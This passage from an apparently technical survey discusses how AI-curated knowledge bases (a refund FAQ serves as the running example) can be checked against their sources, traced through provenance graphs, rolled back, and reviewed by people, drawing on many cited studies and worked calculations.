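Even so, the gate rejected 21 of the 50 true facts in LoCoMo-Contam. It gave "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" a score of 0 because the memory contained that information only indirectly, in a longer sentence about something else. Facts scattered over a long conversation are hard to confirm from any one passage. An explicit refund rule should be easier to confirm, but an FAQ entry that combines a policy, a courier's notice and a product page could be hard to confirm for the same reason.

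Changing the model made a large difference. On LoCoMo-Contam, contamination fell to about 19% with either Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.3 70B, and to 29.7% with Llama 4 Scout. Repeating the request helped very little. On MemContam, going from one request to ten reduced Qwen's contamination from 6.9% to 5.6%. Those runs used a looser threshold that varied with the size of the store. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced Qwen's contamination from 6.9% to 1.2%. Most of the method's benefit comes from comparing the fact with its source, and little comes from repetition.

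A team should also expect far fewer than half of its candidate facts to be false. If only 5% were false, the pass rates from LoCoMo-Contam would leave 2.7% of the stored facts false, and those from MSC-Contam would leave 3.0%. At the LoCoMo-Contam rates, the team would also lose 42% of its true facts.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The false facts in these tests are true sentences with a detail changed on purpose. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, gives reason to doubt that a check that catches such errors will also catch the ones models make on their own. He set the thresholds of several detectors to catch about 95% of unsupported answers, then counted how many sound answers they also flagged. His combined detector, which uses NLI and text similarity, flagged no sound answers when he made the unsupported ones by swapping answers between questions. On RAGTruth, a collection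 of responses by six models with errors marked by people, it flagged 87.7% of the sound answers.

He compared more detectors on HaluEval, a set of false answers written by ChatGPT.

| Detector | Unsupported answers caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning (OpenAI's large embedding model) | 94.9% | 100% |
| One NLI model | 94.2% | 100% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
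| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

A gate that flags every sound answer would store nothing. The third row is the most relevant to Bidirectional RAG because one of its two models is from the same DeBERTa family as Chinthala's. The pair did better than the single model, but a gate built on it would still reject more than half of the good text. *FaithLens* (2025) also describes NLI checks as weak on varied and fine-grained errors. Chinthala's threshold wasn't designed to catch 95% of false answers, so his gate presumably rejects fewer good answers and lets in more false ones.

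GPT-4o-mini was much better than similarity scores at recognising sound answers, but it missed a third of the unsupported ones. Missing more unsupported answers accounts for a minor part of its advantage. Sinha estimates that similarity scores would still flag about 78% of sound answers if they caught only 67% of the unsupported ones.

Results on planted errors do sometimes carry over to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for unsupported claims in reviews of scientific papers, trained only on errors that a model had inserted. Its developers ran it on 1,161 real reviews, in which they had found 20 genuine errors by hand. It caught all 20, but also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250. That rate could be acceptable for a gate if discarding a sound text does little harm. A person who had to read every flagged text would find a real error in about one of every 14.

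Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, recommend treating a detector's score as a result for that detector on that test only, because tests differ in how their errors arose, what they count as an error and whether they judge sentences or whole answers. By that standard, the 1.2% from MemContam is weak evidence about a company's FAQ. A team would learn more by checking a few hundred of its own curator's drafts by hand.

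### How errors feed back

Zhang and Li's experiment doesn't support their claim that contamination compounds over time. Over 100 turns on MemContam, the contamination rate without a gate stayed at 50% because the researchers added false facts at a constant rate. In a corpus with write-back, the system also writes new texts based on false ones it stored earlier.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the false share of a corpus that has become mostly self-written. Suppose that 5% of new texts are false because the model makes a fresh mistake, and that a further $0.8p$ are false because the model repeats something false from the corpus. The probability that a new text is false is then

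$$q = 0.05 + 0.8p$$

The 0.8 is deliberately high because models rely heavily on text they wrote themselves. Without a gate, the false share of the corpus moves towards the false share of the new texts. If the corpus starts clean and each batch of new pages replaces the last, the false share rises to 5%, then 9%, then 12.2%. It settles where $p = q$, at $0.05 / 0.2$, or 25%, which is five times the rate at which the model makes fresh mistakes.

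Now add a gate that admits 80% of true texts and 20% of false ones. The false share of what it admits is

$$p = \frac{0.2q}{0.2q + 0.8(1 - q)}$$

and this settles near 1.7%. The next table varies the share of false texts that get through.

| Gate | False texts admitted | False share of new drafts | False share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Good checker | 20% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
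| Mediocre checker | 50% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Checker that can't tell true from false | 80% | 25% | 25% |

A gate keeps false texts out, which also leaves the model fewer of them to repeat. Even the mediocre gate cuts the share of false texts by almost three quarters. With the pass rates from LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam, the share would settle at about 4.8% and 5.8%, respectively.

The gate in the last row rejects a fifth of all drafts but achieves nothing. A gate's effect depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which can't be worked out from the total number of rejections. Chinthala's gate rejected 72% of answers, but we can't tell which row it belongs in without knowing how many of the rejected answers were false.

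The calculation is too kind to a gate like Chinthala's in one respect. It assumes that the gate is equally good at catching fresh mistakes and repeated ones. But Bidirectional RAG checks an answer against the documents it has just retrieved, and some of those are its own earlier answers. If a stored page wrongly says that customers can never return opened software, a new answer that repeats the claim has perfect support. Suppose the gate admits 20% of fresh mistakes but 80% of repeated ones, the same as for true texts. The false share then satisfies

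$$p = \frac{0.01 + 0.64p}{0.77}$$

and settles at 7.7% instead of 1.7%. A curator can avoid this by checking every draft against raw sources only, so that a false page can't vouch for its own copies.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A check against raw sources can still fail if the checker misreads them in the same way as the writer. Suppose the policy says, "Software may be returned within 14 days unless the seal is broken, except where the disc is faulty." If the model takes this to mean that customers can never return software with a broken seal, it may well approve its own wrong summary. For that kind of mistake, the check performs close to the last row of the table, even if it catches wrong numbers well.

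In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, drew 15 more answers to each, and separated constant errors, which appeared in every answer, from errors that varied. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones. The researchers tested a detection method that looks for disagreement between a model's answers, and scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on constant ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on constant errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75, but still did worse on them than on varying errors.

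The models in this study answered from memory, while ConsistencyGate gives the model the source text, which should prevent many such errors. Still, if the model misread the text the same way each time, that would explain why ten requests to the same model were hardly better than one.

The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the checker, and Tan and colleagues found support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Adding signals from a second model also helped detect consistent errors in all four models they tested. But their method reads the second model's internal states, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see.

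Other evidence is less encouraging, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more often, and accurate models agreed more than weak ones, even across companies. When one model graded another, it marked their shared wrong answers as correct, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

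The 9.6% and the 60% don't conflict, because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues started from everything one model consistently got wrong, including questions the other model answered correctly, and the models gave free-form answers. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes and still tend to agree with it on questions hard for both.

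More recent work on models as judges is consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of its comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant when every judge's vote counted as independent evidence, but not when the analysis allowed for shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models even shared errors with a different kind of model, built for grading. These studies concern preferences and grades, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to checking a summary against its source.

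In the calculation above, two checkers that each admit 20% of false texts and make independent mistakes would together admit 4% of false texts and 64% of true ones. The false share of the corpus would settle at about 0.3%. If the second checker always agreed with the first, the share would stay at 1.7%. Real pairs of models fall between these cases, so a second model is worth having, but its approval isn't independent confirmation.

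### False sources

No grounding check can catch an error in the source. Suppose someone in the legal department types 41 days into the refund policy instead of 14, and the curator copies the number into the FAQ. The grounding score is close to 1, the citation is correct, and all five of ConsistencyGate's requests show that the policy supports the claim. The gate's prompt also instructs the model to ignore outside knowledge. This is sensible in general, because the model's own knowledge may be out of date, but here that knowledge is the only thing that might make 41 look odd.

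Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithful text, which its source supports, from factual text, which agrees with the world. A text can be either without being the other. Zhang and Li's contamination rate measures only faithfulness, so a memory store that perfectly copied a false policy, an expired policy or a planted page would have a rate of 0%. They warn that users may take a filtered memory for a verified one, especially in medicine, law and finance. An independent second source may expose an error in the source, and an employee who has to approve the entry may happen to know the real rule.

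Grounding checks also reject true statements that no source contains. In the Amazon case, nothing in the existing documents supported the time limit that the engineer knew about, so a gate would have rejected the new entry that filled this gap. To let such knowledge in, the system has to treat the engineer's reply as a raw source, and the gate then cannot check whether the engineer was right.

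## How can the origin of a statement be recorded and its errors undone?

Some errors will get past any check, so a team also needs a way to repair them later. Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot promised a refund the company doesn't give. Someone has to find the page that contains the promise, the document behind that page, and every other page that repeats it. With thousands of derived documents, this is practical only if the software kept a record, called provenance, of where each one came from.

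### What to record

For an FAQ entry on refunds, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Refund policy, version 1, section 2 |
| Time | Written on 3 March; policy in force since 1 January |
| Author | The curator, with the name and version of its model; approved by a named employee |
| Passages used | Everything in the prompt when the model wrote the entry |
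| Later edits | 9 April: the curator shortened the entry; the earlier wording is in the archive |

A link to "the refund policy" keeps working after the policy changes, so without a version number nobody can tell that the FAQ was based on the old one. *MemShift* (2026) describes a system that keeps a minimal record for this purpose. With each derived memory, it stores the number of events in the memory's sources, the version of the definition behind it, and its writer. If any of these changes, the system marks the memory for repair.

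If the team discovers that one model tends to leave out exceptions, they can use the author field to find and recheck everything that model wrote. Nobody can reliably fill in this field later by looking at the text.

Provenance can be more or less detailed:

| Kind of record | Example | Use when the refund rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level label | "Written by the curator from company documents" | Lets search rank or filter pages by type, but doesn't identify the pages that rely on the policy |
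| Statement-level link | "You have 30 days" comes from section 2 of the policy | Lets someone check one sentence against its source |
| Derivation graph | Policy → summary page → FAQ | Leads to every page based on the policy, directly or indirectly |

*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes software that builds such a graph automatically for a group of agents. When an agent writes a memory, the system attaches the identifiers of the memories the agent had retrieved and the sources it could see. If an agent turns a poisoned document into a note, and another agent summarises that note, the system can follow the links back from the summary and lower the trust rating of both the note and the summary. This would help with the planted page that gave customers 90 days, because the FAQ's record would list the page even though the FAQ's text didn't mention it.

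Because the software records the sources, the model can't omit one. But the software also records passages the model read but didn't use, so the graph will contain too many links.

### The refund period changes

Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. The curator wrote the summary page from the old policy, and the FAQ from the summary page and a courier's notice. With a complete graph, the repair takes four steps:

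1. A member of staff adds the new policy, which states that it replaces the old one. The curator archives the old version with its end date.
2. Software follows the links from the old version to the summary page and on to the FAQ, and marks both for checking.
3. The curator compares the statements on those pages with the new policy.
4. It corrects both pages from the policy itself and records the new links.

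With statement-level links as well, the third step might go like this:

| Page | Statement | Recorded source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Refunds are available for 30 days." | Old policy | Rewrite with 14 days |
| Summary | "A team leader approves large refunds." | Old policy | Keep, because the new policy has the same rule |
| FAQ | "You have 30 days to ask for a refund." | Summary | Rewrite from the new policy |
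| FAQ | "After three weeks you can still get your money back." | Summary | Mark as invalid and remove from search |
| FAQ | "Print your return label on the courier's website." | Courier's notice | Keep, because it doesn't depend on the policy |

The curator has to make this comparison because a link shows only that a page may be affected. The system in *TRACE* (2026) applies explicit withdrawals directly. For implicit changes, it uses a similar two-step process, first collecting possible conflicts broadly and then checking each against the original records. A change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one, but a later conversation about trains doesn't cancel a travel plan just because the topics overlap.

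Plain links also don't show how a statement depends on its sources, a problem that *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out. Database researchers have a notation for this, called provenance semirings, in which multiplication means that a result needs both inputs and addition means that either is enough. Let $p$ be the old policy, $c$ the courier's notice and $a$ the consumer protection act. "You can post the item back within 30 days" needs both the policy and the notice, so its provenance is $p \cdot c$. "You can return faulty goods" appears in both the policy and the act, so its provenance is $p + a$. Withdrawing the policy means setting $p = 0$:

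$$0 \cdot c = 0 \qquad\qquad 0 + a = a$$

The postal rule loses its support, but the rule on faulty goods is still supported. A plain graph would not show this difference, because both statements would have two incoming arrows. However, the method was designed for a class of database queries. When a model writes prose, someone still has to judge whether a statement needed both sources.

Timing can cause errors too. The same survey warns that a request during maintenance may read a revised fact alongside a summary that hasn't been updated. The team could hide the marked pages until they are ready, but some customers' questions would go unanswered in the meantime. Or it could prepare all the changes in a new snapshot and switch search over at once, as LinkedIn's pipeline allows. Customers would get consistent answers, but the answers would follow the old rule until the switch.

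### A missing link

Now suppose the curator wrote the FAQ from the summary page but recorded only the courier's notice as its source. The software finds the summary page but not the FAQ, because no recorded link connects them. The curator corrects the summary page and the log shows a completed repair, but the FAQ still contains the 30-day promise.

A structural check, like the one in SOMEM, would catch a link to a deleted page, and software could also flag a page with no links. Neither check would flag this FAQ, because it has a valid link. A search for "30 days" would miss an entry that says "a month". To be safe, the team would have to compare every page about refunds with the new policy, which is the work the graph was meant to save.

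Existing memory systems apparently do badly even without an obvious gap like this. *MemDerive* (2026) tested them on questions whose answers depend on several records and change as new ones arrive. The systems did worse than ordinary search over the raw records and rarely updated their derived memories when new records only implied a change. The paper recommends treating derived memories like a database view, a stored query result that the database updates when the underlying tables change.

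### PACMI

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested what an agent gains from following such links. Truth maintenance systems have used the same idea since the 1970s, recording the reasons for each belief and withdrawing the belief when its reasons fail. *PACMI* applies this to memories in ordinary language and keeps the old text to answer questions about the past.

The system uses four states, from most to least current: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. When new evidence arrives, a model compares it with stored memories and identifies the ones it directly replaces. Code then follows the links from those memories, and the type of each link determines the state of the memory it leads to. A memory that the old fact supported now needs verification. A decision that used such a memory becomes historical only. If several paths lead to the same memory, it gets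 the least current of their states.

In the paper's example, an agent learns that a hotel is sold out. The note that a room was available is then marked as superseded, the claim based on it as needing verification, and the booking decision as historical only. A similar note that doesn't depend on the room stays active, although a system that relied on similarity might have downgraded it. The rule that makes decisions historical wouldn't suit an FAQ, which usually needs a correction, so a company would have to choose its own link types.

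The test had 100 cases, each with six old memories and one new fact. For each case, the agent answered one question about the present, one that assumed the old fact was still true, and one about the past. The test used an adapted version of CUPMEM that doesn't follow effects to other memories. A-MEM links related notes without tracking whether they are still valid.

| Method | Present | False premise | Past | All questions |
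|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| A model rewrites old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| CUPMEM-style system | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| A-MEM-style system | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers and the A-MEM-style system made 29, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, errors on the false-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. Without link-following, PACMI's errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$, with the usual threshold at 0.05).

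Following the links gave every affected memory the right state, while without this step none of the memories further down the chain changed. This confirms that the code works but is little evidence of the method's value, because Wang and colleagues had annotated the links in advance and the correct states followed automatically from them. The researchers acknowledge this and don't count the result as an advantage over the other methods, which had no graph. They haven't tested the system on links that a model finds for itself, or on a graph with errors.

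The small size of the test may also explain the small effect on answers. The prompt held five of about seven memories and included the new fact 98.7% of the time, so the answering model could usually work out what had changed. In a company's corpus, search might return only the FAQ, and a warning on that page could matter more. The test also couldn't show whether PACMI marks too much, because it had nothing like the FAQ's sentence about return labels, which is linked to the old fact but unaffected by the change.

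PACMI made 400 extra model calls over the whole test, compared with 100 for each of the other updating methods. The premise check accounted for the entire difference, so a team that wanted only the link-following could skip the check and make 100 extra calls.

### How accurately models link sentences to sources

Software can record which documents were in the prompt, but a model or a person has to identify which source sentence led to which generated sentence. *TROVE* and *GenProve* test whether models can do this. Both use the same three main types of link. Suppose a policy contains the sentence "Customers may return opened software only if the disc is faulty." An FAQ sentence that copies it is a quotation, and one that condenses several clauses of the policy is a compression. "You can't return an opened game because you didn't like it" is an inference.

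*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tracing finished texts back to their sources. People had checked and completed the reference links for about 5,200 sentences in English and Chinese. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an overall F1 of 51.2 out of 100. It scored about 65 for finding the right source sentences, but only about 39 for identifying the type of link.

The model's overall score rose from 9.6 when it read the full sources to 51.2 when a search program first narrowed down the candidate sentences. GPT-4o gained much less, from 44.9 to 49.0, and labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compressions. People found the types difficult too. Agreement between annotators was 0.60 to 0.74 for the source sentences and 0.49 to 0.62 for the types, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

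This kind of tracing could help fill in missing links in an old corpus. But Zhu and colleagues note that their test contains no invented text. A curator's page might include a sentence with no source, and a model might link it to the nearest match.

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models provide the links as they wrote. Each sentence a model writes comes with one or more entries of the form (document, sentence, type), and an entry counts as correct only if all three parts match the reference. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 12,540 annotated answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward good wording and correct links.

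| Model | F1 for exact links |
|---|---|
| GenProve (trained Qwen3 8B) | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B without this training | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 |

Ordinary training on the examples produced nearly all of the gain, since the score was already 50.5 before reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only correct links, the score rose to 60.3, but the answers became much less like the reference answers. GPT-5's low score may be partly due to its wording, because the test compares links against a reference answer, and GPT-5's answers resembled the reference less than most models' answers did. Requiring an exact match is also strict when two neighbouring sentences give the same rule.

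GenProve scored 92.4 when only the document had to be right. That result is much more useful for a curator, which needs only the document to know that a policy change affects the FAQ. Sentence-level links would reduce how much a team has to recheck, but they aren't accurate enough for the team to safely skip sentences without a link to the changed policy. Models in both studies had the most trouble with inference, which is also where a changed rule is easiest to miss. For example, the sentence about getting money back after three weeks depends on the 30-day rule but doesn't mention 30 days.

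### Cited sources and actual origins

Even a correct link may not show where the model got the claim. Suppose the model learned in training that the law gives customers 14 days. It writes this in the FAQ, finds a passage in the consumer protection act that agrees, and cites it. The passage supports the claim, but the model would have written the same sentence without it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens by changing the sources. For example, if the passages and the model's answer both gave the year 1982, the researchers replaced it with a false year in every passage and title, then asked again. If the model answered with the false year, it had used the passages, but if it still answered 1982, it had used its memory. They asked each model 800 questions and discarded unclear cases.

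| Model | Claims that came from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited a source about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. But the exact rates depend on the false value. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a year by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. Some models may therefore have rejected a passage only because its false value was implausible. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5 14B gave the false value with a warning that the source seemed wrong, which would be helpful in a curator that found a typo in a policy.

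An NLI check like the one in Bidirectional RAG couldn't distinguish claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. It scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the models, where guessing scores 0.5. Abbas and colleagues say the cause is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in their test, the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage with the claimed value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. Comparing the numbers would have separated the two groups, so the result also shows how badly the NLI model handled numbers. Their explanation is more convincing for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory agree and no test of support can tell which one a claim came from.

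The risk is probably lower for a company's own rules than for an amended consumer law. When Qwen2.5 7B could produce the value without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. After a law is amended, the graph will correctly send the curator back to the FAQ, but the model may then write the old rule again from memory and cite the new act. The team therefore has to check the rewritten page as well as the link. All the models in this study are small, and nearly all the results concern numbers in short factual answers.

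Documents can also influence an answer without being cited. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed retrieved documents one at a time and looked for changes in the answer or its citations. In their worked example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. This is only one example, and their method sets the threshold for influence so that about half of the documents count as influential. They didn't measure influence in their full run of 7,405 questions because each question would have taken about 11 model calls. Still, the example gives curators a reason to record everything in the prompt, not only what the model cites.

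### Version history and rollback

Once the team has found the affected pages, it needs their earlier versions to undo the damage. A version history keeps each old text with its date and author. An append-only log records every change as a new entry, and nobody can edit or delete existing entries. *VCT* (2026) applies this principle to conversations with a model. If a user goes back and asks for a different response, the system adds a branch and leaves the original in place.

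A system can keep old values without making everyday answers worse. The system in *MoM* shows the current value first and opens the history only when a question requires it. Filtering the retrieved text with the system's graph reduced the rate of outdated answers about changed facts from 19.4% to 10.9%.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (2026) rolls back an agent's whole memory and lets the user describe the version they want in ordinary language. It contrasts this with a feature in Google's Vertex AI that restores single memories by version number. Both approaches have drawbacks for a curator. Suppose the curator put a wrong rule in the summary page on 1 April and copied it into the FAQ a week later, and the team notices on 1 May. Restoring the whole corpus to 31 March would also undo a month of correct changes, while restoring only the summary page would leave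 the error in the FAQ. A derivation graph shows which pages depend on the mistake, so the team can restore or rewrite only those.

Rollback doesn't correct text that has already left the corpus. Customers have read the wrong answer, an employee may have pasted it into an email, and a partner's website may have copied the FAQ. If the log also lists the pages used for each chatbot answer, the team can at least find the customers who received the wrong rule and write to them.

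Deletion is harder still. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, the deletion has to cover the source, the documents derived from it, and any cached copies, according to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*. The graph helps find these, but the version history also contains a copy of the data. Marking a document as invalid, which is enough for an outdated refund rule, doesn't satisfy a request for erasure.

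### Cryptographic proof

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. Cryptography can make later changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns a document into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. A Merkle tree combines many fingerprints into one. For four documents with fingerprints $h_1$ to $h_4$, the combined fingerprint, or root, is

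$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end. To prove that the first document belongs to the collection, the company provides that document, $h_2$ and $H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the one the company published earlier. For a million documents, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints. *MemMark* (2026) uses a signed tree of this kind to record an agent's decisions about its memory.

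*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI and found that none provided cryptographic provenance for the documents they search. All four could return sources or citations with an answer, but the citations were not protected against later changes. The review used product documentation from 22 May 2026 and covered AWS in less depth than the others, so it could have missed a newer or undocumented feature.

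Such a proof would establish that a document existed in exactly this form at a certain time. If the company kept the only copy of the root, it could change the documents and calculate a new root. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) describes how some services put the fingerprint on a public ledger, which gives outsiders a dated copy to compare with. A digital signature would also show that the holder of a particular key approved the document.

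Researchers are working on proofs for other parts of the process. *Atlas* (2026) cites V3DB, a system for proving that a search ran correctly on a fixed snapshot of a collection. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes a certificate with each answer that lets anyone check the origin and credibility scores of the documents behind it. But a committee assigns those scores, and the certificate can't prove that they are right.

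None of this proves that the curator summarised a document correctly. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) likewise says its memory system guarantees that a user can recover every recorded source of a memory, but not that the generated summaries are true.

A support team that mostly deals with accidents would gain more from complete links and a version history than from cryptographic proof. Such proof becomes useful when someone outside the company has reason to doubt its records. If a customer claims that the FAQ promised 30 days in March, for example, it would show what the page said then. It would not show that the content was correct. If the legal department signed a policy that mistakenly said 41 days, the proof would only confirm that the department had signed it.

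## What can human reviewers check, and does their review work?

An employee who knows the refund rules may catch a mistake that passes every grounding check, such as the policy that says 41 days instead of 14. People can also notice that an FAQ entry has lost an exception, or that a sentence is true but will mislead customers. But they can catch these problems only in the changes they read, and an AI curator can write much faster than anyone can review.

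### When a person can act

A person can intervene at six points in an AI curator's work, from choosing its sources to undoing its edits. For most of these points, the evidence comes from people describing what they do, but two studies tested how people work with review tools. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) gave Wikipedia editors a tool that points out contradictions. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) showed researchers the evidence behind a model's answers while the researchers edited text the model had drafted.

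| When a person acts | What the support team would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sources | Decide which policies and notices the curator may read | In use, by Karpathy's own account |
| Setting the rules | Forbid the curator to change a refund period without a signed policy | In use in LLM wikis and on Wikipedia |
| Approving edits | Read a change before it goes live | In use at Amazon for corrections to documentation; Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested a display that could help |
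| Resolving contradictions | Decide whether 14 or 30 days is right | In use in one person's wiki; Semnani and colleagues tested a tool that finds contradictions |
| Sampling past edits | Check a random selection of last month's changes | In use for new Wikipedia editors, as spot checks |
| Ordering a rollback | Restore the FAQ as it was before a bad edit | In use on Wikipedia; *ChronoMem* proposes it for an agent's whole memory |

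Karpathy reads the edits after each source and tells the model what to emphasise. For a company wiki, he mentions human review of updates only as a possibility.

The commenter under his note who blocks serious contradictions has automated part of the work. When a new source arrives, a model compares it with the 8 to 15 pages it affects and grades any conflict. Mild conflicts and differences in scope, such as a 14-day rule for software and a 30-day rule for hardware, go through with a flag. For a serious conflict, the model adds a line marking it as unresolved. A short script searches every page for such lines and blocks the changes from being saved until the commenter has settled the conflict and written down the reason.

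The script costs almost nothing to run because it doesn't use a model. But it can find only the conflicts that the model has detected and graded as serious. If the model wrongly classifies the new 14-day rule and the old 30-day rule as applying to different products, both stay in the wiki and the commenter gets no alert. Neither Karpathy nor the commenter reports how many errors they catch this way. Their accounts show that one person can run a personal wiki like this, but a company has more sources and more people who disagree about them.

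### Finding contradictions for people to resolve

According to Semnani and colleagues, people are generally good at judging whether two statements conflict but slow to find the page with the conflicting statement. Their system, CLAIRE, therefore does the searching, one statement at a time. One example, from Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, is "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936". A model searches the rest of Wikipedia in up to ten steps, retrieving 15 passages per search. Between searches it can look up a technical term or request a report on people with similar names, so that it doesn't confuse them. It then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the statement is to contradict something else. The statement about Costa conflicts with his own article, which gives his date of birth as February 1902, so he was 34.

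The researchers built CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights doubtful claims and links to the conflicting evidence. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another article without it. Without the extension, they could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour on average with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

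This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. The paper also doesn't report whether anyone checked that the inconsistencies the editors recorded were real, and the editors' greater confidence isn't evidence that they were.

CLAIRE does much worse without a person. On 478 test facts, it correctly decided whether there was a contradiction 69.3% of the time. A simpler method, which searched once and asked a model for a verdict, scored 69.0%. A system that never reported a contradiction would have scored 59.0%, because that share of the facts had none. CLAIRE's lead over the simpler method was slightly larger on AUROC, the chance that a system gives a contradictory fact a higher score than a consistent one. CLAIRE scored 75.1% and the simpler method 73.0%, while guessing would score 50%. The test was hard because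 the researchers kept only facts for which a first search found possible conflicts. The scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better.

In a random sample of 700 facts from Wikipedia, which gives a better idea of what a reviewer would see, CLAIRE flagged 44 as contradictions and people confirmed 23 of them. Almost half the flags were false alarms. Still, a reviewer would have to check about 30 random facts to find one of these contradictions, but only about two flagged facts. The 23 confirmed cases, or 3.3% of the sample, are a minimum, since CLAIRE will have missed others.

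Repeated false alarms could still lead reviewers to dismiss flags without reading them. One editor was impressed that the tool listed 126 possible inconsistencies within a few minutes, but another felt "very annoyed every time it was wrong". For example, the tool had wrongly treated a building's Georgian style and Palladian influence as incompatible.

The flags also take time to check. When Semnani and colleagues built their test set, 17 outside annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. All had graduate degrees, and the system had already collected the evidence and written the arguments for both answers. If a company had 10,000 facts and the same rates as Wikipedia, CLAIRE would flag about 630, and checking them would take about 68 hours. That may be reasonable for a one-time clean-up that finds about 330 real contradictions, but it is a lot of work to repeat every week.

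Some decisions are hard even when reviewers can see the evidence. If one page gives a city's population as 4.8 million and another gives 5 million, the second figure may just be rounded. The researchers wrote guidelines for such cases, and a support team would need its own. The team could accept both "about a month" and "30 days" in a newsletter, but not in a statement of customers' rights.

A contradiction also doesn't show which statement is right. More than half of the contradictions in the test set concerned numbers, and in 23% of all cases the two numbers differed by just one unit, often a year. Someone has to open the original source to settle them. And if a curator copies the same mistake onto every page, there may be no contradiction to find. CLAIRE was designed for an encyclopedia with many authors, so a company with a single curator would probably get more from comparing its derived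 pages with the raw sources than with one another.

### Showing reviewers the evidence

An employee who has to approve an FAQ entry needs to see what it is based on. Most AI search tools offer only a link or a quoted passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a system that splits both the model's answer and the source papers into claims and matches them. The reader can see which claims in the answer are supported by a paper, which aren't, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

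The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants could question the model about the papers while editing, and the researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text. Each participant used PaperTrail for one text and an ordinary display, which showed the quoted source passage, for the other. The order of the displays was random.

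To measure how far participants relied on the model, the researchers compared its draft $x$ with the edited version $y$:

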